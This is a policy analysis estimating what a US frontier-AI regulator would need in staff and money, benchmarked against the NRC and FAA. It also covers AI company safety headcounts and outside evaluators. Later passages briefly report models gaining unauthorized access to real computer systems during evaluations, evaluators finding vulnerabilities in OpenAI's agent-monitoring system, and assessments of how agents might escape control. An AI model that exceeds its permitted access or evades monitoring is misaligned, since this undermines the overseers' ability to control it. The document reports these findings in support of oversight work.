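The NRC's work starts before a company builds anything. In 2027 it plans to have 49 people reviewing seven applications for construction permits, or seven people per application, and 18 more advising 13 companies that have not yet applied. Once plants are running, the NRC uses 40 staff to examine their control room operators. It also reviews changes to the plants, and expects 522 license amendments and exemptions in 2027.

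The NRC uses 280 people to inspect power reactors. Some are resident inspectors, who work full-time at one plant and can enter its control room on any day. The NRC has traditionally stationed at least two at each plant, so the country's roughly 55 plants would need at least 110 of the 280. The others are mostly specialists who visit several plants. A separate group of 89 covers cybersecurity, emergency planning, mock armed attacks on plants and a 24-hour operations center. Resident inspector is among the jobs the NRC most needs to fill, so proposals to place government evaluators inside AI companies may face similar hiring problems.

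Another 88 people research subjects such as fire, aging metal and human error, so that the agency can check a company's analysis against its own, and 26 write rules. The operating reactor budget has no separate line for enforcement, because inspectors in four regional offices gather most of the evidence and work with a central enforcement office on penalties. The program also has 283 supervisors and support staff, slightly more than the number of people inspecting power reactors.

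The NRC is moving its operations center, a data center, and secure rooms for intelligence analysts to another government building, where they will fill one floor and a third of another. It originally expected the move to cost $30.5 million and now expects $36.9 million. The cost of the design work alone rose from $0.6 million to $2.4 million. Compared with this move, the $155 million to $275 million set-up cost of CAISI+, which has to protect model weights from foreign governments, looks less extravagant.

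### Staff and dollars per reactor

Dividing the 2027 request by 95 reactors gives very different answers depending on which costs go into the sum.

| What the figure includes | FTEs per reactor | Dollars per reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Whole agency | 27 | $9.4 million |
| Operating reactor program with its share of support | 17 | $5.8 million |
| Oversight and licensing only | 8 | $2.2 million |
| Inspections of power reactors only | 3 | $0.7 million |

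The first row is a poor measure because it includes oversight of hospitals, waste sites and unbuilt reactors. The second is the fairest average. But overseeing a 96th reactor would add less than $5.8 million a year, because the NRC would not need to rewrite its rules, open another operations center or repeat its research on aging metal. The added cost would probably fall between the figures in the last two rows, plus some support costs. It would be lower still for a second reactor at an existing plant, where inspectors already work.

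The return of the Palisades plant in Michigan raised the number of operating reactors from 94 to 95, and the NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) lists it among the reasons that the annual fee per reactor did not rise further. Splitting the same bill among 94 reactors would have raised the fee from $5.55 million to about $5.61 million. An extra reactor lowers the fee only if it adds less than the average cost to the bill.

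For an AI regulator, the average of 17 people per reactor is instead too low, because the shared work now spread across 95 reactors would be spread across only seven frontier developers. That ratio would give the regulator about 120 people, at about $41 million a year. If it instead had as many people for research, rules and emergencies as the operating reactor program (168), plus eight for each developer and support staff in the NRC's proportions, it would have nearly 400 people. They would cost about $135 million a year at the NRC's average of $342,000 per person, or about $180 million at the Institute for Progress's $456,000.

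Both parts of that estimate are guesses. A frontier developer would probably take more work to oversee than a single reactor, and nobody has shown that AI research would need as many people as reactor research. Still, a regulator modeled on the NRC but overseeing seven companies would cost much less than the NRC.

### What the NuScale review took

The NRC's review of NuScale Power's small modular reactor is one of the best documented design reviews. NuScale applied on December 31, 2016, and the NRC gave the design final approval in January 2023, just over six years later, in *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification* (2023). The technical review ran from March 2017 to August 2020, within the planned 42 months. The application was 12,000 pages long, and auditors could consult more than 2 million further pages, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *NRC Approves First U.S.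 Small Modular Reactor Design*.

Modern Power Systems, a trade magazine, put the first phase of the NRC's NuScale review at 115,000 hours. NEI (2018), the nuclear industry's trade association, reported that NuScale had run up $29 million in costs after 14 months and expected a final bill of $55 million to $65 million. If the hours and the $29 million cover about the same period, the NRC was charging around $250 an hour, and at that rate the whole review would have taken 220,000 to 260,000 hours. That is high but plausible, since six completed design certifications in the NRC's *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2025) took between 108,000 and 257,104 hours, with an average of 179,395.

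An NRC reviewer spends about 1,481 hours a year on direct work, after leave, training and administration. NuScale's review therefore took roughly 150 to 175 person-years, or 40 to 50 people working full-time for three and a half years. The fees were still a modest part of the cost of design approval. NuScale said it had spent more than $500 million and 2 million hours of labor preparing the application, according to World Nuclear News' *NuScale SMR receives US design certification approval*. It had also paid the NRC $12 million during eight years of discussions before applying.

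Critics of the NRC consider all this excessive. The Breakthrough Institute's *Lessons from NuScale's Design Certification Process* points out that the reactor is a smaller, simpler version of a type the agency has regulated for decades, so more unusual designs could fare worse. NEI complained that the cost of design reviews had more than quadrupled and that NRC staff had asked for more information than they needed to judge safety. It also argued that inefficient reviews harm safety by holding back better reactors. A large staff can plausibly make these problems worse, since every specialist has a reason to ask more questions and the applicant pays for their time by the hour.

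The NRC accepts some of the criticism. Its *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022) admits that the agency never gave NuScale an estimate of the hours its review would take and exceeded its own internal estimates. The agency had also split the work among separate branches, whose reviewers did not always know how much their part mattered to the reactor's overall safety.

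The NRC replies that NuScale applied before the design was ready. The company had not finished the piping design, and tests of a new valve in the emergency cooling system led to design changes during the review. The NRC and NuScale had to resolve 29 especially difficult issues, including the possibility that the chain reaction could restart after the emergency cooling system had operated. NuScale also missed its own 60-day target for answering questions about 30% of the time. The NRC had warned in *Counting the Costs on Advanced Reactor Reviews* (2015) that incomplete information would very likely make reviews more expensive.

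The NRC (2025) later approved a more powerful NuScale design in under two years, ahead of schedule and under budget. This supports the NRC's argument that unfamiliar and unfinished work was the main problem, because the reviewers already knew much of the design. But the NRC had also changed its methods by then, as the critics wanted, so the result supports their argument too.

The NuScale record is better evidence against badly organized reviews than against large staffs, because fewer people asking the same questions would have taken longer. It is also weak evidence on whether the NRC slowed nuclear power as a whole, since nuclear power's growth also depends on construction costs and electricity prices.

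### Who pays

By law, the NRC must recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, apart from certain excluded work such as preparing rules for advanced reactors. In fiscal 2026 it aimed to recover $818.8 million, or 84% of its budget. About $188 million was to come from hourly charges for reviews and inspections, and about $631 million from annual fees. The annual fee for each operating power reactor was $5.55 million.

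The NRC's hourly rate for 2026 is $337. The agency calculates it by dividing $788.9 million in costs by the 2.34 million hours of direct work it expects. Those costs include the pay of staff who do direct work, the cost of those who support them, and the agency's general overhead. Support and overhead make up more than half the rate. Developers of advanced reactors pay $154 an hour, which covers the reviewers' own pay and benefits, and taxpayers cover the rest.

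At $337 an hour, a reviewer's 1,481 hours come to about $499,000 a year. The Institute for Progress's $456,000 is an average across all staff, including support staff, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but the institute's estimate does not look inflated. The earlier example of 20 model reviews a year needed an average of 22 reviewers, assuming they spent all their paid time on reviews. With the NRC's allowance for leave and training, it would need about 30.

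If frontier developers were charged similar fees, the amount would depend mostly on the size of the regulator. The table assumes that fees cover 84% of the regulator's budget and that developers split them equally.

| Yearly budget | Recovered in fees | Each of seven developers | Each of five developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $84 million (equipped CAISI) | $71 million | $10 million | $14 million |
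| $155 million (highest CAISI+ operating cost) | $130 million | $19 million | $26 million |
| $892 million (NRC request) | $750 million | $107 million | $150 million |

The largest companies could afford any of these sums. A developer with $500 million in revenue could probably afford the first, but the last would take more than a fifth of that revenue. Charging by the hour would tie part of the fee to the work each company creates for the regulator. A month-long review by 13 people would cost about $760,000 at the NRC's hourly rate, so a developer with four models to review each year would pay about $3 million.

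With so few payers, an AI regulator would depend more on each one than the NRC does. If one of 95 reactors closes, each of the others pays about 1% more. If one of seven developers stopped building frontier models, the other six would each pay 17% more, or the regulator would have to shrink. Each company would also know how much the regulator depended on its money.

An AI regulator funded by fees could still depend on Congress for its budget. Congress sets the NRC's total budget each year and subtracts the fees from what taxpayers provide. The Great American AI Act draft would give CAISI more freedom to spend its fees than the NRC has.

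The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021), a think tank that supports advanced reactors, argues that fee funding makes it harder for the NRC to assign staff to new technology. It also objects to open-ended charges, which applicants must pay before they have any revenue. The NRC is now capping its charges for some reviews. Caps protect small companies, but if a review exceeds its cap, other companies or taxpayers presumably must cover the difference.

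### How far the comparison holds

The main argument for using the NRC as a model is that a severe reactor accident could injure many people who never dealt with the company, and so could the worst misuse or loss of control of an AI model. Compensation afterwards would be inadequate in either case. Both industries also have few enough operators for inspectors to get to know each one well. The NRC continues to oversee reactors after licensing them, and its operating reactor program has almost 50% more people in oversight than in licensing. An AI oversight budget that covers only reviews before release would leave out the equivalent of the NRC's larger job.

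Speed is the most obvious difference. The NRC expects that in 2027 it will be reviewing ten applications to run reactors beyond 60 years. AI developers replace their models within months, so several newer models would appear before a review as long as NuScale's was finished. The month-long AI review in the earlier example takes about 2,250 hours, roughly 1% of NuScale's total. An AI regulator would need far less time for each product, but it would have to keep rebuilding its tests.

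Nuclear standards are also mature. An inspector can compare a valve with the plant's license and an established engineering code, but much of the equivalent for AI does not exist yet. A reactor also stays in one place, and engineers can calculate how much heat its fuel can produce. Someone who steals an AI model can run copies anywhere, and users may find abilities that the developer missed. These differences would shift an AI regulator's staff toward research and rule writing and away from routine inspection.

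The NRC's treatment of small changes might be the most useful part of its system to copy. In its new reactor program, a license amendment has taken 263 hours on average, compared with 179,395 for a new design. In the earlier example, 40 substantial modifications a year added about 43 reviewers because each one received a full review. At 263 hours each, the same modifications would require about seven reviewers. But until testers can predict which behaviors further training will change, a short review of a model could miss important changes. Engineers usually know which parts of a plant a new pump can affect, while further training can change a model's behavior in areas the developer never meant to touch.

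## Federal Aviation Administration certification staffing as a benchmark

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether a new aircraft design is safe enough to carry passengers, much as the NRC does for reactor designs. But the FAA lets manufacturers' own employees make many of the detailed safety decisions on its behalf. This delegation keeps the government staff small, but it failed badly at Boeing.

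### The small part of the FAA that approves aircraft

The FAA as a whole is a poor benchmark because most of its employees run the country's air traffic control system. The Aircraft Certification Service, which approves designs and oversees factories, is part of the agency's Aviation Safety organization, where larger offices license pilots and inspect airlines.

| Part of the FAA | Fiscal 2026 budget | Staff |
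|---|---|---|
| Whole agency | $22.6 billion | 44,846 FTEs |
| Aviation Safety | $1.8 billion | 7,482 FTEs |
| Aircraft Certification Service | $379 million | About 1,600 (estimate) |

The first two rows come from the FAA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027*. The figure for the service's budget comes from the Aerospace Industries Association (AIA, 2026), a manufacturers' group that asked Congress not to cut that budget. The staff estimate assumes that the service spends as much per employee as Aviation Safety does on average, about $241,000. On that basis, the service has less than 4% of the FAA's staff and less than 2% of its budget.

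Even this small part of the FAA has about 38 times CAISI's appropriation. It covers much more than airliners. The country has 1,312 approved aviation manufacturers, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan*. At the end of fiscal 2025, only 57 inspectors below supervisor level covered the manufacture of large transport aircraft, and 194 covered all other manufacturing.

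### How a new aircraft gets approved

A manufacturer begins by applying for a type certificate, the FAA's approval of a design. The company and the agency then settle which safety rules apply. A completely new airliner has to meet the current rules, plus special conditions for any novel feature the rules don't cover. A new version of an older aircraft can follow some of the older rules, as Boeing's 737 MAX did.

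The FAA and the company then agree on a certification plan. For each requirement, the plan specifies how the company will show that the design complies, for example by calculation, laboratory test or test flight, and whether an FAA engineer or a delegate will judge the result.

The company runs the tests and writes the safety assessments. Someone then examines the evidence on each requirement and makes a finding of compliance, an official decision that the design meets that requirement. FAA pilots fly the aircraft, and other FAA staff decide what training airline pilots will need. Once all the findings are complete, the FAA issues the type certificate.

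The factory needs a separate approval, and each finished aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate, which the Senate Commerce Committee describes as a finding that the aircraft matches the approved design. FAA inspectors also audit the factories. In these audits, they can find problems such as debris on the floor, poorly trained workers, or parts that don't match the design, according to a background memo from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024).

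The manufacturer produces the evidence whether or not the FAA delegates, so delegation mainly changes who judges it. Traditionally, the FAA appointed individual engineers at a company and supervised them directly. Large manufacturers now use an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which the FAA authorizes a unit inside the company and the company manages the unit's members. At the end of 2025, the Aircraft Certification Service oversaw 63 such organizations and 1,889 individual designees.

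The FAA can delegate most certification work to manufacturers. In 2015 the Transportation Department's Inspector General reported that one manufacturer had approved about 90% of the design decisions for its own aircraft, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *How the FAA Ceded Aviation Safety Oversight to Boeing*.

Delegation also affects who pays. Aircraft manufacturers pay the salaries of their own delegates. The NRC bills a reactor designer for each hour of review, while about 96% of the FAA's 2027 operations request would come from an aviation trust fund that gets most of its money from taxes on tickets and fuel.

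### Boeing's 1,500 delegates and the 42 officials overseeing them

In 2020 the Inspector General reported that a 42-person FAA office oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees who could act for the FAA. That is about 36 Boeing employees for each person in the office.

The ratio needs careful interpretation. In a 2020 pilots' forum discussion, *Inspector General report says Boeing shielded key 737 Max details from FAA*, one contributor called it "somewhat misleading" because the 1,500 worked across the whole company, only a fraction of them had anything to do with the 737 MAX, and many did fairly routine tasks. Another said the ODA system largely isolates Boeing's delegates from FAA staff, who do not supervise them directly. The comments are anonymous, but both points are consistent with how the system works.

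If the FAA had replaced all 1,500 Boeing delegates with full-time employees at Aviation Safety's average cost, it would have spent about $361 million a year, almost as much as the whole Aircraft Certification Service receives. If the delegates spent only a quarter of their time on FAA work, 375 employees could have replaced them for about $90 million a year.

### What investigators found after the 737 MAX crashes

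Two 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor reading caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognize such a malfunction and correct it within seconds.

The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG) found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, HSToday reported. This is more troubling than a broken rule would have been, because it means the process could approve a dangerous design even when people followed it.

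The FAA also lacked the knowledge to question Boeing's work. According to DOT OIG, the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Its guidance dealt poorly with new technology in existing aircraft models. An international panel of regulators concluded in 2019 that extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the FAA is sufficiently involved. But it found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate.

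Workload made this worse. DOT OIG found that engineers in the FAA's Boeing office struggled to balance certifying aircraft with overseeing the delegates, and that the FAA had not begun to focus its oversight on the greatest risks. An engineer with a certification deadline has a reason to put off checking a delegate's completed work.

DOT OIG also found that Boeing's ODA did not ensure that delegates were independent enough. The problem continued after the crashes, when the FAA was reviewing the aircraft for its return to service. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

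More staff would have eased the workload, but 42 extra engineers might still have missed the danger if Boeing had disclosed no more about MCAS than it did.

### The 2020 reforms and what auditors have found since

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act required the FAA to approve each employee a manufacturer chose as an ODA delegate, and it restricted company interference with delegates' work. It also gave the FAA more enforcement powers.

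Two senior House Democrats, DeFazio and Larsen, explained why those powers mattered. A warning was supposed to tell pilots when two sensors gave different readings, but it worked only if the aircraft's buyer had chosen an optional display. Boeing knew this for more than a year but told customers only after the first crash. The FAA took no action against the delegates because they had followed their approved process.

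The FAA took several years to carry out some of the reforms. It updated its main ODA order in fiscal 2025, around four years after the act passed, to strengthen its oversight of delegates and set out how to deal with interference. It has added certification engineers and hired industrial and systems engineers to help oversee delegated organizations. It hired 60 safety engineers in 2025 and planned to hire 90 in 2026. But over the next decade it expects to hire an average of 75 a year and lose 66, a net gain of only about nine a year.

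In January 2024 an improperly installed panel, called a door plug, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX soon after takeoff. This was a manufacturing failure, so better design reviews would probably not have prevented it. DOT OIG (2024) then audited the FAA's oversight of Boeing's 737 and 787 production. The auditors judged that oversight "not effective" and made 16 recommendations, according to FLYING's *DOT Audit*.

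Much of the problem was how the FAA used its inspectors. AIN's *DOT IG* (2024) reported that the agency did not use data to choose what to audit and had not designed its audits to give a comprehensive picture. Extra inspectors would have helped less if the FAA had sent them to the wrong places. In early 2026 the agency was still testing changes it had drafted to its factory oversight procedures in response to the Inspector General's recommendations.

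The FAA can also take back delegated work. It withdrew Boeing's power to issue final airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX and 787 because of production problems, and its own inspectors took over. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of the certificates again, with the company and the agency alternating weeks. A regulator can take back work only if it has enough staff to do it.

Staffing remains a weakness in 2026, especially among inspectors. The FAA hired 338 safety inspectors in fiscal 2025 but lost 424. In March 2026, the deputy inspector general told a House committee that shortages made it hard for the agency to complete all its required inspections and retain institutional knowledge (Behm, 2026). The FAA sometimes uses video for inspections that should usually be done in person, according to Bloomberg Government's *FAA Inspector Shortage Threatens Air Safety, Watchdog Warns*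 (2026).

AVweb's *Audit Finds FAA Oversight Gaps At United* reports that a third of the jobs were vacant in the FAA office that oversees United Airlines. This is the worst recent vacancy figure, but it concerns airline maintenance, so it is weak evidence about aircraft certification. It does show that even an established safety regulator can have far fewer staff than approved jobs.

In its 2027 budget request, the FAA asks for 24 new positions in the Aircraft Certification Service and promises more inspectors at Boeing and other manufacturers. Yet its workforce plan forecasts that the number of inspectors for large-transport manufacturing will fall from 57 to 53. The forecast may leave out positions that Congress has not yet funded, or the agency may intend to move inspectors from elsewhere.

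### What delegation saves

If certifying a product takes 100 person-years of checking and the government delegates 90, it still has to do the other 10 itself and check the delegates' work. The table shows how the government's total work depends on the number of delegates each government checker oversees.

| Arrangement | Government person-years | Delegate person-years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delegation | 100 | 0 | 100 |
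| One checker for every 36 delegates | 12.5 | 90 | 102.5 |
| One checker for every 10 delegates | 19 | 90 | 109 |
| One checker for every 4 delegates | 32.5 | 90 | 122.5 |

Delegation reduces the number of government staff in every case, but it increases the total work because someone has to check what the delegates do. The apparent saving is largest when the government does the least checking. An agency under pressure to save money can therefore look efficient while losing the ability to tell whether its delegates are right.

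The saving would also be smaller for frontier AI than for aircraft. In the earlier example, 20 model reviews a year needed about 30 government reviewers. If developers' employees did 90% of the work and the government had one checker for every 10 of them, it would need only about six people, too few to properly cover biology, chemistry, nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. With two experts in each field, the government would need 10.

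At the Institute for Progress's average cost per employee, cutting the staff from 30 to 10 would save about $9 million a year, roughly a tenth of the institute's budget for an equipped CAISI. Delegation saves the FAA a great deal because it makes thousands of detailed decisions about many products, while an AI regulator would oversee only a few companies.

### The arguments over delegation

The best argument for delegation is that the people who know a complicated aircraft best usually work for the company that designed it. The FAA could not quickly replace them. Hiring 1,500 engineers at its planned rate of 75 a year would take 20 years, even if nobody left. The average new employee in Aviation Safety is 46 years old because the agency needs experienced people, many of whom would have to come from the industry.

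Defenders of delegation can also point to a long record of safe flying. The FAA and its predecessors have delegated some work since the 1920s, and DOT OIG's audit of the 737 MAX certification acknowledged the agency's historically excellent safety record. Congress has repeatedly supported delegation because it costs the government less and speeds up approvals.

Critics reply that delegates depend on the manufacturer for their pay and promotion. Senator Richard Blumenthal said the ODA program had "effectively left the fox guarding the henhouse." DOT OIG, an expert panel and Senate investigators have reported undue pressure on delegates at Boeing. The long safety record is also weaker evidence for the current system than it seems, because much of it dates from when FAA staff supervised individual delegates more closely.

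The FAA's approach to enforcement can add to the problem. The agency prefers to solve safety problems by working with companies, and the Inspector General's list of challenges for 2026 includes balancing that approach with compliance (AIN, 2026). Collaboration encourages companies to report their mistakes. But if a company's employees make the findings and the regulator is reluctant to punish the company, there may be nobody trying hard to uncover problems.

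The evidence from Boeing supports delegating routine decisions more than delegating novel or dangerous ones. A company engineer can reasonably confirm that a familiar bracket is strong enough, but FAA engineers should have examined MCAS themselves, because it was a new system that could force an aircraft's nose down. Someone still has to recognize which decisions are routine, and that is difficult when a company's safety assessments make a system look less dangerous than it is, as Boeing's did with MCAS.

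### How AI models differ from aircraft

AI resembles aviation in several ways that make delegation attractive. Developers employ many of the leading experts, know their own models best and can test them during training. They also often release modified versions of earlier models, and the 737 MAX shows that a seemingly small change to a familiar product can introduce a new danger.

The comparison fails mainly because frontier AI lacks safety standards as specific as aviation's. An airliner's structure must withstand 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service. The manufacturer must show that everyone can leave a full cabin within 90 seconds using only half the exits. Any failure that would destroy the aircraft must have an expected rate of less than about once in a billion flight hours.

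No government has agreed on comparable standards for AI models. Experts can measure whether a model helps a novice with part of a biological weapons procedure, but they have not settled how much help is too much, or how many failed attempts to provoke dangerous behavior would show that a model is safe. FAA delegates decide whether a design meets government standards. Without such standards, delegates at an AI company would often have to decide what the standards should be, even though their employer wants to release the model.

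The private auditors in the Great American AI Act draft would work for separate firms, so they should face less pressure from a developer's managers. They would still need clear standards, which the government would have to write even if it delegated the audits.

Failures are also easier to detect and correct in aviation than in AI. After a crash, investigators can usually recover the flight recorders and find the faulty part, and the FAA can then order repairs to every similar aircraft. A person who misuses an AI model may never report what it did, and a developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies. The absence of known disasters would therefore be weaker evidence in AI than in aviation that a company's delegates were doing their job.

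AI oversight would be simpler than aviation oversight in one respect. Each aircraft needs its own inspection because workers can assemble it badly, but copies of an AI model are identical, so a regulator would not need to inspect each one. It would still have to check changes to the model's instructions, safeguards and connected tools, which can make the same model behave very differently.

These differences make the FAA's ratio at Boeing almost useless for setting an AI budget. If seven developers each had 50 delegates, the Boeing ratio of one official for every 36 delegates would require about 10 officials, costing less than $5 million a year. Giving each developer its own 42-person office would require 294 officials and cost about $134 million a year. The higher figure is probably far too large, because Boeing has many more products and delegates than an AI developer would. The lower figure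 would be enough only if a ratio that failed at Boeing worked for AI, which lacks aviation's mature standards.

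## The safety teams of AI companies and the capacity of outside evaluators

Delegating oversight to AI developers would mean relying on their own safety staff, whose numbers the companies do not publish. The best public count is 373 people at four leading developers in early 2026. Outside evaluators are much smaller, although METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, now raises more from donors than CAISI gets from Congress.

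### How many people work on safety

*Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint from March 2026, reported a count of safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The companies declined to give figures, so the columnist asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. The firm identified 373 full-time safety staff, or about 3.4% of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic had 119 of them, and the other three companies had 254 combined.

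Glass.ai defined safety broadly, counting people who align AI tools with human values, keep them secure or protect users' mental health. It also included temporary fellows and participants in bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws. The count probably still misses employees whose public profiles contain little about their work. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the count too low but offered no alternative figure.

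There is no reliable separate figure for OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short commentary on the column, gives about 200 safety staff for OpenAI and two or three for xAI without citing a source. If those numbers fit within Glass.ai's total, Google DeepMind has about 50. A more cautious estimate is 50 to 200 at each of the two larger companies, based on about 250 between them and at least 50 at each. If Glass.ai missed half of the relevant staff, the range would be 100 to 400.

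| Company | Safety staff, March 2026 | Basis | Work included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 119 | Glass.ai's count, which Anthropic disputes | Alignment, security and user protection, with no breakdown |
| OpenAI | 50 to 200 | Estimate from Glass.ai's total | Same |
| Google DeepMind | 50 to 200 | Estimate from Glass.ai's total | Same |

It is unclear from the column whether policy staff count. Job advertisements cannot fill these gaps because a team with 20 open jobs could be large and growing or might not exist yet, as the research organization Epoch AI points out.

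### Why the totals are hard to compare

In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic divides safety work into security, safeguards against dangerous use, alignment and policy, and expects people in many departments to contribute. An honest count of its safety staff could therefore include only alignment researchers or everyone who contributes.

A staff total can also depend heavily on its date, as Anthropic's reassignment of roughly 150 product engineers shows. In April 2026, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defenses. The engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer, before Anthropic disclosed the reassignment on August 31 in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*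 (2026).

In May, adding the 150 engineers to Glass.ai's 119 people would have given a total of 269 safety staff. By August, the same method would have given a number much closer to 119. Even the May total would have been debatable, because reliability work keeps a service running for paying customers as well as making it safer.

For about a month that spring, Anthropic also froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which it trains models. Staff who had built the environments spent the time testing and repairing them, and the company flagged problems in more than 10% of those in use. These staff were doing safety work, but few counts of safety staff would include them.

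The 150 engineers alone outnumbered CAISI's staff by at least five to one. A company can reassign that many people within weeks, while a government center has to recruit them. Even so, Anthropic acknowledges that the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, in which its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Rep. Casar's office pointed out in a letter to the company that the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

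Headcounts also leave out computing power. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a new safety research team, then dissolved the team within a year, according to Mint.

### Public and private pay

According to Mahmood, the median software engineer at an AI company earns more than $500,000, over two and a half times the top of the main federal pay scale. Pay at nonprofit evaluators falls between the two. A job listing for a METR evaluator in Berkeley offered $286,000 to $503,000.

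| Employer | Yearly pay |
|---|---|
| Federal government, top of the main pay scale | $195,200 |
| CAISI experts under the Great American AI Act draft | Up to a little under $300,000 |
| METR, technical evaluator | $286,000 to $503,000 |
| AI companies, median software engineer | More than $500,000 |

CAISI would therefore struggle to outbid even a nonprofit. The middle of METR's salary range is about $199,000 above the federal maximum. Paying that much more to the 109 people in the Institute for Progress's equipped CAISI who would build evaluations, run tests or monitor AI would add about $22 million a year in salaries. The institute's loaded cost of about $350,000 per employee is less than the middle METR salary.

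Special hiring authorities narrow the gap only if they raise the limit on pay. Powers to hire without the usual competition can save months but don't help recruit a candidate who wants $400,000. CAISI could use the Great American AI Act draft for any number of experts, but it would help most with junior hires because its pay ceiling just reaches the bottom of METR's range. H.R. 9363 allows special pay for only 15 people, enough for a few team leaders.

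The Intergovernmental Personnel Act already lets federal agencies borrow people from universities and some nonprofits and cover all or part of their usual pay. Agencies cannot use it to borrow staff from for-profit companies, which employ many of the people CAISI needs.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, described the pay gap to the House science panel in July 2026 but gave no figure for it. Asked about CAISI's funding, he said the center "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported. The "tours of duty" he proposed would make the center less productive. If testers stayed for two years and spent their first three months learning the job, a center would need about 114 people to do the work of 100 trained testers and would have to replace 57 of them every year.

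Short tours could also create conflicts of interest, because testers might soon want jobs at the companies whose models they review. Requiring testers to wait before taking such jobs would reduce the problem but discourage applicants. Some companies also impose waiting periods. Fortune (2025) described noncompete clauses at Google DeepMind that reportedly barred some researchers from joining rivals for six to 12 months. A government agency is not a rival, so it might be able to recruit these researchers during that time, depending on their contracts.

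### The evaluators' staff and money

METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. That is seven times CAISI's yearly appropriation, although donors may pay the $71 million over several years.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes new researchers, operations staff and policy staff but doesn't give a total. At an assumed $600,000 per employee per year, including computing and overhead, the $71 million would pay for about 59 people over two years or about 24 over five. METR probably has the money for roughly 25 to 60 people, which would make it about the same size as CAISI or somewhat larger.

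Between March and mid-November 2026, METR published at least ten evaluations, reviews and investigations of AI companies. It also has to protect what the companies show it. Attackers stole one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An organization that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target, so it will have to spend more of its budget on security as its access grows.

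Apollo Research studies whether models deceive the people who control them. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) reports three people in a new San Francisco office and a goal of more than ten by the end of the year. Apollo also has staff in London and planned a Washington office, but the update gives no total headcount or budget. The Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *Apollo Research* quotes a commentator's guess of $15 million a year for Apollo and $5 million for METR. The METR guess now looks far too low, so the Apollo guess also deserves little weight. At the same $600,000 per person, $15 million would pay for about 25 people.

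In December 2024, Apollo Research (2024) was looking for philanthropic donors who would commit at least $1 million on a recurring basis, and its leaders spent much of their time raising money. In January 2026, it announced that it would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. It now sells software that monitors AI coding agents. Sales could free its leaders from fundraising, but Apollo would have a conflict of interest if the developers it assesses became important customers.

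Donors also support organizations that measure AI progress without auditing companies. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Money is probably no longer the main limit on the best-known evaluators, but they still have to find experts and get the companies' permission for internal access.

### What two researchers can do in three weeks

From July 21 to August 11, 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to test the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the researchers' access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. Someone accompanied both on site, and the OpenAI devices they used could not leave the building.

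The evaluators found several new vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. The public got only a broad summary, on October 22. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not disclose what it had redacted. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws in its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. They tested the system as it stood on or before July 21, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked.

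The visit took six person-weeks, or about 240 hours. One METR employee had earlier spent three weeks on a similar test at Anthropic. If an overseer tested five such systems at each of seven developers twice a year, it would carry out 70 tests. At six person-weeks each, and with the NRC's allowance for leave and training, the tests would require about 11 full-time employees, or about $5 million a year at the Institute for Progress's average cost per employee. If writing reports, negotiating redactions and verifying repairs doubled the work, the overseer would need 23 employees.

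Those 23 people would check individual systems rather than whole companies. METR's pilot *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, assessed how AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape control. The assessment window ran for four weeks, from February 16 to March 16. METR thinks assessing a whole company periodically is a more promising way to find this kind of danger than reviewing each model at release. Periodic assessments would also make the workload easier to plan, since the overseer could set the dates.

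### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Anthropic announced in October that six METR employees had office space, company computers and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted information.

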